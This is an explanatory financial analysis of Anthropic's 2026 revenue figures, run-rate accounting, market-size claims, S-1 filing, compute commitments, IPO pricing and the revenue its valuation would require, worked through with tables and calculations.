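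### Revenue by the end of July

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, collected several run rates that Anthropic had announced: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, more than $30 billion on 6 April and more than $47 billion in May. He thought them trustworthy because they appeared in announcements to investors, whom a company can't legally deceive. The next figure, more than $65 billion at the end of July, came from a person familiar with the matter rather than an announcement. That person said Anthropic had given the figure to investors, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail (2026).

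*Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings* (Gerut, 2026) reports a higher outside estimate. In July, Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, shared data from the research company TickerTrends that put Anthropic's run rate at $74.1 billion. Salesforce is both an investor in Anthropic and a customer, and neither company confirmed the number.

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and monthly subscription revenue by 12, then adding the results, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted by Willison. If usage brought in $4 billion over 28 days and subscriptions brought in $1 billion a month, the run rate would be $52 billion plus $12 billion, or $64 billion.

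This method makes the figure sensitive to one unusual month. Willison relays an Axios item about a company that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it hadn't limited its employees' use. That mistake would add about $6 billion to the run rate, an eighth of the May figure, and the customer would presumably not repeat it. Buntz describes a wider fashion for "tokenmaxxing", in which businesses encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible until they saw the bills and imposed caps.

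Quarterly revenue is a firmer starting point because it counts sales already made. Documents for prospective investors showed preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, up from $4.73 billion in the first and $787 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026).

Growth in the run rate was already slowing, from about 44% a month between the end of December and the middle of May to about 14% a month between then and the end of July.

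### Counting sales through cloud partners

Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune in December 2025 that the company's revenue would probably pass OpenAI's within a year. By August it seemed to have done so easily. Axios, in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), put OpenAI's latest run rate at $40 billion but warned that the two companies might not measure revenue the same way.

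Anthropic counts the full price of Claude sold through Amazon's cloud, including Amazon's cut, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Which method a company uses depends on whether it is the principal, responsible for delivering the product, or an agent helping someone else sell it. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed for Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), said two companies with the same business model could legitimately reach different answers.

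OpenAI emphasized the difference. In an internal memo in April, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, claimed that Anthropic had overstated its $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion, Gizmodo reported. Without that $8 billion, Anthropic's run rate would have been lower than OpenAI's at the time. Rolfes said in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* that neither company was reporting its run rate on a basis that would withstand a major audit.

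Other evidence suggests a smaller adjustment than Dresser's 27%. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that deducting the partners' cut would lower its revenue by 6–10%, leaving it $19–21 billion ahead of OpenAI. That fits the forecasts in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, where the cut grows from $1.9 billion in 2026 to $6.4 billion in 2027, roughly a tenth of the revenue Anthropic then expected. Reducing the July run rate by Dresser's 27% would still leave Anthropic with about $48 billion.

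However, adjusting only Anthropic's revenue doesn't show how much customers spend on each company's models. Patience estimates that OpenAI records about 20 cents in revenue for each dollar customers spend on tokens through a cloud partner. If $1 billion of OpenAI's revenue came from these cloud sales, customers would have spent $5 billion, and Anthropic's method would count the full $5 billion as revenue. The gap in customer spending could therefore be narrower than the gap in what the two companies keep.

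Anthropic's method is better suited to a comparison with a TAM, because a TAM counts everything customers would pay. An investor interested in profit has to deduct the cloud companies' share. If Anthropic's 2028 forecast uses the same accounting as its run rate and the cloud companies still take a tenth, up to $20 billion of the forecast revenue would go to them.

### The forecast as a share of the market

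The forecast implies these captured shares of a $30 trillion market:

$190 billion ÷ $30,000 billion ≈ 0.63%

$200 billion ÷ $30,000 billion ≈ 0.67%

These shares are maximums, because the reported market was *more* than $30 trillion. They are about four times the share implied by Anthropic's second-quarter sales, and well above the shares that Uber (0.19%) and SpaceX (0.07%) had captured in the last full year before their IPOs.

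The percentage sounds easy to reach, as Sahoo pointed out, but only because the market estimate is huge. The same forecast looks quite different beside smaller estimates:

| Market | Yearly size | Share needed for $190–200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported TAM | More than $30 trillion | At most 0.63–0.67% |
| Damodaran's high scenario for AI | More than $10 trillion | At most 1.9–2.0% |
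| World knowledge work, at a tenth of wages | $3.1 trillion | 6.1–6.5% |
| World software spending in 2026 | $1.4 trillion | About 14% |
| Current revenue from AI products | $250 billion | 76–80% |

Anthropic would have to sell the same amount in every row. The bottom row best shows how large that amount is, though the market for AI products should be far larger by 2028. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the entire generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June, after removing double counting. Anthropic forecast that it alone would be selling more than that two years later.

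### The growth the forecast requires

To calculate yearly growth, an investor needs a figure for Anthropic's 2026 revenue. The $65 billion run rate is a poor substitute because sales in the first half were much lower. If sales had stayed at their July pace through December, the year's total would have been about $49 billion, more than the $35–44 billion Rolfes estimated in June. Buntz estimated roughly $60 billion, assuming that monthly sales would rise gradually to $10 billion in December.

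Two years separate 2026 from 2028, so the required growth is the square root of the increase:

Yearly growth = √(2028 revenue ÷ 2026 revenue) − 1

| Revenue in 2026 | Assumption about the rest of the year | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| $49 billion | Sales stay at the July pace | 97–103% |
| $60 billion | Sales rise to $10 billion a month | 78–83% |
| $70 billion | Sales rise faster than that | 65–69% |

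In the middle case, revenue would rise from $60 billion to about $108 billion in 2027 and $195 billion in 2028, increases of about $48 billion and $87 billion. Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, had revenue of $215.9 billion in its last fiscal year, according to Gerut.

The forecast looks easier to meet when measured by monthly sales. Sales were $5.4 billion in July and would have to average about $16 billion a month in 2028. Reaching that would take growth of about 5% a month, roughly a third of the pace between May and July. Rolfes was probably thinking of this when he told Morningstar that the July run rate was already a third of the 2028 projection and that Anthropic was likely on track.

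Epoch AI researchers You and Bye offer reasons for both doubt and confidence. They note that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. Anthropic and OpenAI had both done so, and their combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. One explanation is that coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to set off a single burst of sales, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and OpenAI's growth slowed sharply the year after that. Alternatively, each new ability could bring in new customers, and growth would last as long as the models kept improving.

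You and Bye also calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. The same caution applies to Anthropic's market claim. Even if the company met its 2028 forecast and then grew 80% a year, its revenue wouldn't reach $30 trillion until about 2037.

### What customers, prices and computing capacity must do

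A $3 trillion market would have ample room for $200 billion of sales, so the forecast doesn't depend on the $30 trillion figure being right.

**Customers must stay and spend more.** Analysts measure this with net revenue retention, which is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group, including customers who have since left, spent a year earlier. Rolfes estimated Anthropic's at 140% in June. At that rate, customers who spent $60 billion in 2026 would spend about $118 billion in 2028, and new customers would have to supply the other $77 billion. At 120%, they would have to supply $109 billion.

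The 140% retention figure may also overstate demand. Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and large sources of its revenue, and Rolfes thought related companies like these could account for 15% to 30% of sales. He argued that if they provided more than a quarter, the retention figure would partly measure Anthropic's arrangements with its partners instead of independent demand.

**Usage must grow faster than prices fall.** Ramp's figures showed the average price of a token falling by 41% between March and September. Even if it fell by only 40% over a whole year, Anthropic would have to sell three times as many tokens each year to raise annual revenue by 80%, or nine times as many after two years. Rolfes was optimistic about this, citing July data from Vercel, whose platform gives web developers access to AI models. The number of tokens rose 59% while the average price fell 13.6%,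 so spending rose 37%. That is encouraging, but the data come from one platform whose customers are mostly software developers, who have adopted AI fastest.

ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* described how this condition could fail. Cheap open models would take over most business tasks, finance chiefs would cut their AI budgets, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would compete for the customers who still wanted the most powerful models. ION thought those customers were probably too small a market to support $200 billion of revenue in 2028. Google had already cut the price of one subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month and temporarily halved the price developers paid for a new model. ION stressed that this was not its base case and did not estimate how low revenue might go.

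Computing capacity must arrive on time. Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter and projected 56 cents for the second, according to Rolfes. At 56 cents, Anthropic would spend $109 billion on computing in 2028 if its revenue were $195 billion. It would spend about $59 billion if it reached the 70% gross margin that Rolfes thinks it needs and computing were its only direct cost.

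By then, Anthropic had agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, Amazon $100 billion over ten, and the chip company Broadcom $63 billion by 2027, according to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). It was also paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that either side could end with 90 days' notice. Spread evenly, the Google, Amazon and SpaceX deals come to $65 billion a year. The actual payments will probably be uneven, and some of the capacity will go to training new models. Still, the total suggests that Anthropic would need to get much more revenue from each dollar of computing, or sign further contracts, to reach its forecast.

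A signed contract doesn't guarantee a working data centre either. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes distinguished Anthropic's contracted capacity from capacity that has permits, electricity and running machines. Local opposition, slow grid connections and construction problems can delay a project. Anthropic would then have to limit how much customers use Claude, turn new ones away or buy scarcer computing elsewhere. Buying elsewhere might let it meet the revenue forecast, but with less profit.

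## Checking the claim against the filing, the share price and the revenue it requires

### The market estimate in the prospectus

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing runs to 335 pages, 94 of which list risks, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Hindustan Times reported that the filing put the market at $40 trillion, a third more than the minimum that leaked in August, and tied this figure to the economic value of knowledge workers' output.

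A $40 trillion estimate is compatible with the Journal's article, which gave no maximum. But that doesn't show Anthropic made the same calculation both times. The company could have changed the year, the occupations or the price of the work between August and October.

An estimate based on output rather than pay overstates what firms would spend on AI. Suppose an accounting firm charges clients $190 for work that costs it $100 in wages, and the other $90 covers offices, software, taxes and profit. If AI did the accountant's job, the firm would save the $100 and perhaps some rent, but it wouldn't give up its profit as well. As a rough guide, if knowledge workers receive 52.4% of what they produce, which is the world labour share, the pay behind $40 trillion of output is about $21 trillion, well below August's figure.

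Anthropic could try to collect the full $190 by selling finished accounts directly to the public. It would then have to take on many of an accounting firm's costs and compete with its own customers. Such competition has already lost Anthropic business in law, according to a Forbes report cited in the research firm Sacra's profile of the company. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

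As in August, the total alone is not enough to work out how Anthropic reached it, because different calculations give the same figure. For example, $40 trillion is a third of world GDP and also two-thirds of the $60 trillion estimate of knowledge workers' output.

Some of the filing's closest readers focused on other parts of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed ten takeaways, none of them about market size. He thought the core of the business plan was "closing the loop", meaning that AI would increasingly improve itself, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without this. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) described an ambition to turn Claude into millions of autonomous collaborators that work on assignments for weeks.

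Those plans matter to the market estimate because, as Howard Marks argued, AI is worth far more when it replaces workers than when it assists them. But Anthropic was careful about promising results. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "we do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates". Anthropic added that it could not assure investors of any growth.

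### Results through September

The first version of the S-1 contained accounts only to the end of June. Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mowshowitz rejected the suggestion that the company had been hiding a bad quarter, since it had first filed only 26 days after the quarter ended and needed longer to prepare full accounts.

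| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure cost per $1 of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | 72 cents | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 48 cents | Profit of $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 58 cents | Loss of $567 million |

The filing also reported revenue of $4.6 billion for all of 2025. That is about half of Anthropic's $9 billion run rate at the end of the year, and 0.015% of a $30 trillion market.

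Anthropic added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so its growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Percentage growth often slows as a company gets bigger, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a larger base.

Lower prices explain only a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If customers had bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Mowshowitz blamed a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

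Sacra's estimate for October gives him some support. Sacra put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $80 billion at the end of that month, up from $65 billion in July, or growth of about 7% a month. That is half the rate between May and July, but faster than the roughly 5% a month needed to meet Anthropic's August forecast for 2028. If sales stayed at October's pace, fourth-quarter revenue would be $20 billion and the total for 2026 about $53 billion, less than the $60 billion Buntz estimated in the summer.

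Existing customers supplied much of the growth. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, while Rolfes had estimated 140% in June. The gap is so wide that the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. The 900% rate can't last long because many customers were only trying Claude out in 2025, and a company can move from a trial to regular use only once.

The filing also showed how much Anthropic relied on a few customers and marketplaces. The Axios article *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it. Customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules supplied 5% to 7% of nine-month revenue,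 or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, which Anthropic will lose wherever it enforces those rules.

Most of the third quarter's operating loss came from two items. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

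The quarter's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that holders can exchange for shares. Anthropic had issued these notes to raise money. When the company's valuation rises, the shares it owes become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

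### Doubts about the $2 trillion valuation

At its October investor meeting, Anthropic showed some investors the slowdown before the public saw it, previewing third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45% above the second quarter. By the end of the month, after the doubts that Weinberg and Wilkins reported, some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion instead of $2 trillion, according to Parekh.

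The filing also contained some evidence for optimists. According to Fried, half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but their spending on it was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin concluded, "We are so early." He compared Anthropic's sales with the almost $1.5 trillion a year that 300 million businesses outside China spend on enterprise software, an average of about $5,000 each. Even this optimistic comparison used a market about one-twentieth the size of the $30 trillion one reported in August.

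Customers could afford to spend far more on AI because it is such a small share of their expenses, but they won't necessarily do so. A business may find that 0.1% of its expenses buys all the AI it can use profitably. Electricity, for example, is essential to every office but a minor expense for most.

### Compute commitments

Anthropic's compute commitments are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years. Even after the filing, estimates of their total value varied widely. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attached a "$441 billion asterisk" to the business. Tunguz, whom Fried interviewed, counted $637 billion. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) gives a total of $795 billion over ten years, of which $516 billion was broadly non-cancelable. All of them were writing about the first version of the S-1, so the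 totals probably differ because the writers included different contracts.

A week later the amendment raised the total to $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. This includes leases that have not started and contracts that Anthropic signed after September. Another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments falls outside this total, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), so the two together exceed $1 trillion.

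The timing matters more than the total. Sacra reports these due dates:

| Period | Amount due |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, that would be slightly less than what the company owed for computing and infrastructure alone over the following twelve months, before staff costs. It could cover the difference for some time with its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit.

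The second row averages $116 billion a year. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $116 billion of spending would correspond to about $200 billion of revenue, so Anthropic has been reserving capacity roughly in line with its own 2028 forecast. If revenue reached only $100 billion a year, the contracts alone would cost more than the company took in. This check is rough because contract payments don't always fall in the same year as the accounting expense, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more capacity than it has reserved.

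The contracts expose Anthropic to a glut of computing, but they also protect it against a shortage. In the third quarter, demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had reserved, and it had to rent $5.0 billion of computing at high prices. Nolan thought this might help explain why it was reserving so much. Anthropic expects to replace the expensive short-term capacity as its long-term capacity comes into use.

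Anthropic owes its suppliers minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity, but its customers have committed to spend far less. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, and Anthropic had committed to spend about $65 for every dollar of that.

Some of Anthropic's commitments are easier to exit than others. Fried reports that payments to SpaceX are now due to reach $3.1 billion a month and could total $120.5 billion by the end of 2029. That deal has a 90-day exit clause, so it is a much smaller risk than a lease of the same size that Anthropic can't leave.

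### The listing and the first weeks of trading

Anthropic launched its roadshow on 10 November, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders were selling about 24 million of them and the company the rest. The price range implied a valuation between $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion, counting shares that the company has promised but not yet issued (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO*). The range came out during a sell-off in AI shares (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*).

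Demand was stronger than the price range suggested. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in its base offering, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026). This raised about $81 billion, a quarter more than the original offering would have raised at its highest price. The shares closed 17% higher on 19 November, their first day of trading, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

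Dividing $1.4 trillion by the top of the price range gives about 18 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, Anthropic was therefore worth about $1.49 trillion, three-quarters of the August target.

The shares lost their gains within a week, falling below $83, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they had recovered to about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is about $120 a share and a valuation of $2.16 trillion, more than the bankers had been aiming for in August. Investors who bought at the offer price had made an excellent return in two weeks, although the IPO would have looked like a failure after the first.

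### How much revenue a valuation requires

Anthropic's valuation depends on profits it has yet to make, so an investor can work backwards from the valuation to the revenue those profits would require. The investor first decides what yearly return would justify the risk, which gives the value the company must reach by some future year. Dividing that value by a price-earnings ratio, the amount investors pay per dollar of yearly profit, gives the required profit. Dividing that profit by the net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and tax, gives the required revenue.

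Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the economist Ryan Cummings calculated the revenue Anthropic would need to justify a $2 trillion valuation. They assumed a return of 10% a year until 2031, a price-earnings ratio of 21.3 (the ratio for technology companies in the S&P 500), and a pre-tax profit margin of 30%, which a 21% tax would reduce to 23.7%. On these assumptions, Anthropic must bring in $519 billion a year by 2031, which they described as more than double what Meta makes now and $80 billion more than Google.

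Their inputs give a different answer:

Value in 2031 = $2 trillion × 1.10^5 ≈ $3.22 trillion

Profit in 2031 = $3.22 trillion ÷ 21.3 ≈ $151 billion

Revenue in 2031 = $151 billion ÷ 0.237 ≈ $638 billion

The result is $119 billion higher than the published figure of $519 billion. The most likely cause is the tax. If Anthropic kept the full 30% margin, it would need $504 billion in revenue, which leaves only $15 billion of the difference unexplained. Elsewhere in the essay, Bernstein and Cummings put half of the required revenue at $251 billion, and the implied total of about $502 billion also fits an untaxed margin. They may instead have started from a lower valuation. The same calculation gives $519 billion for a valuation of about $1.63 trillion, which is within the range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that they mention at the start.

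The error doesn't weaken their argument that $2 trillion was too high. With the tax included, Anthropic would need about $200 billion more revenue than Google currently has.

The same method gives these results for the other valuations. The last column measures growth from estimated 2026 revenue of $53 billion.

| Valuation | Basis | Profit needed in 2031 | Revenue needed in 2031 | Yearly growth needed |
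|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.40 trillion | Top of the price range | $106 billion | $447 billion | 53% |
| $1.49 trillion | Offer price, $83 | $113 billion | $475 billion | 55% |
| $1.75 trillion | Close on 19 November | $132 billion | $558 billion | 60% |
| $2.00 trillion | August target | $151 billion | $638 billion | 64% |
| $2.16 trillion | Price on 4 December | $163 billion | $689 billion | 67% |

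Gerut's Fortune headline in August called the profits Anthropic needed "Amazon-style earnings". Amazon earned about $78 billion in 2025. At a price-earnings ratio of 21.3, a company worth $2 trillion today would need to be earning $94 billion. Anthropic earns much less, and its investors want a return for waiting until it earns more, so the profit required in 2031 is nearly twice Amazon's 2025 profit.

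Tunguz's firm, Theory Ventures, estimated a somewhat lower requirement. According to Fried, the firm thinks a $2 trillion valuation would require 50% growth. Five years at that rate would turn $53 billion into about $400 billion, so Theory Ventures probably assumed a higher margin, a higher price-earnings ratio or a different period.

If revenue reached $195 billion in 2028, the middle of Anthropic's forecast range, it would then have to grow by about 35% a year to reach the $475 billion that the offer price required. Along that path, revenue in 2030 would be about $353 billion, almost exactly at the top of the middle scenario that Rolfes had published in June. The offer price was therefore ambitious but within the range that an outside analyst had considered plausible, while the price on 4 December required considerably more revenue.

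According to the filing, about 11,900 customers spent $100,000 or more each in the twelve months to September. They spent $26.1 billion in total, an average of $2.2 million each, and supplied 74% of revenue. If large customers kept that share as revenue grew to $475 billion, Anthropic would need about 160,000 of them at the same average spending. If it won no new ones, each would have to spend an average of almost $30 million a year. A mixture is more likely, for example four times as many large customers, each spending a little over three times as much.

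### How the assumptions change the answer

Each input is debatable, and together they can change the result by hundreds of billions of dollars. The table starts from the offer valuation of $1.49 trillion and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed in 2031 |
|---|---|
| None | $475 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio of 35 instead of 21.3 | $289 billion |
| Number of shares grows 3% a year | $551 billion |
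| Required return of 15% a year instead of 10% | $594 billion |
| Pre-tax margin of 23.9% instead of 30% | $597 billion |

The price-earnings ratio makes the largest difference. Bernstein and Cummings assumed that Anthropic would have the ratio of an average technology company in 2031. If it were still growing at 35% a year, investors would almost certainly accept a higher ratio, and $289 billion might be enough. This is the best argument that their method is too strict.

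Most of the other changes make the requirement harder to meet. American shares have returned roughly 10% a year over the long run, and investors usually demand a higher return from a young company with very large fixed commitments. The lower margin in the last row is the median for technology companies in the S&P 500, as Bernstein and Cummings note, so their 30% was already generous. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 15%, before the cost of paying employees in shares.

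The basic calculation also leaves out new shares. Anthropic pays its staff partly in stock, and it may need to sell more shares to pay for the compute it has committed to buy. New shares reduce existing shareholders' stake, so the company has to be worth more for them to earn the same return.

The offer price is easier to justify over ten years than over five, if growth lasts. With the original inputs, a ten-year period requires about $766 billion of revenue in 2036. Damodaran's likely case for that year is higher, at $1 trillion, but his worst case of $200 billion would leave investors with a heavy loss. An investor who trusts his scenarios could consider $83 a fair price and still believe a large loss was possible.

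### Why the share price can't test the market estimate

The market estimate is one of several numbers behind a valuation, and only their combined effect shows up in the share price:

Valuation = (TAM × captured share × net margin × price-earnings ratio) ÷ growth in value that investors require

At the offer price, the first two terms had to multiply to about $475 billion of revenue in 2031. Many pairs of numbers do that:

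| Market | Yearly size | Share needed for $475 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate reported from the October filing | $40 trillion | 1.2% |
| Estimate reported in August | More than $30 trillion | At most 1.6% |
| Damodaran's high scenario for AI | More than $10 trillion | At most 4.8% |
| World knowledge work, at a tenth of wages | $3.1 trillion | 15% |
| Enterprise software outside China | Almost $1.5 trillion | 32% |

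Someone who believes in a $40 trillion market and someone who believes in a $3.1 trillion market could both have paid $83 for a share if they expected Anthropic to win different fractions of the market. A rise in the share price therefore doesn't show which estimate of the market is right.

Early trading shows that Anthropic's share price depends on much besides the size of its market. Between its low in the first week and 4 December, the company's valuation rose by more than $650 billion, or 45%. Investors learned nothing in those few days to suggest that the value of the world's knowledge work had risen by a similar proportion.

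The base offering of 980 million shares was also only about 5% of the company, so a modest change in demand could move the price a long way. Some buyers had reasons to invest other than the return they expected on the shares. Parekh reported before the listing that companies in the AI chip supply chain would buy $26 billion of shares. They sell the equipment that Anthropic's computing runs on, so they benefit from its spending even if its shares do badly.

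A falling share price would have been equally weak evidence against the market estimate. Uber's shares lost two-thirds of their value within a year of its IPO, but people kept travelling about as many miles as before until the pandemic.

On Bernstein and Cummings's assumptions, anyone who bought at the 4 December share price for a 10% return was counting on Anthropic having about $689 billion of revenue in 2031. They must therefore have expected customers to spend at least that much on AI, and more if Anthropic's rivals survived. That would be hard to reconcile with Damodaran's lowest scenario, in which the whole AI market stays below $1 trillion a year, but it would fit easily into a market of $3 trillion, a tenth of the figure reported in August.
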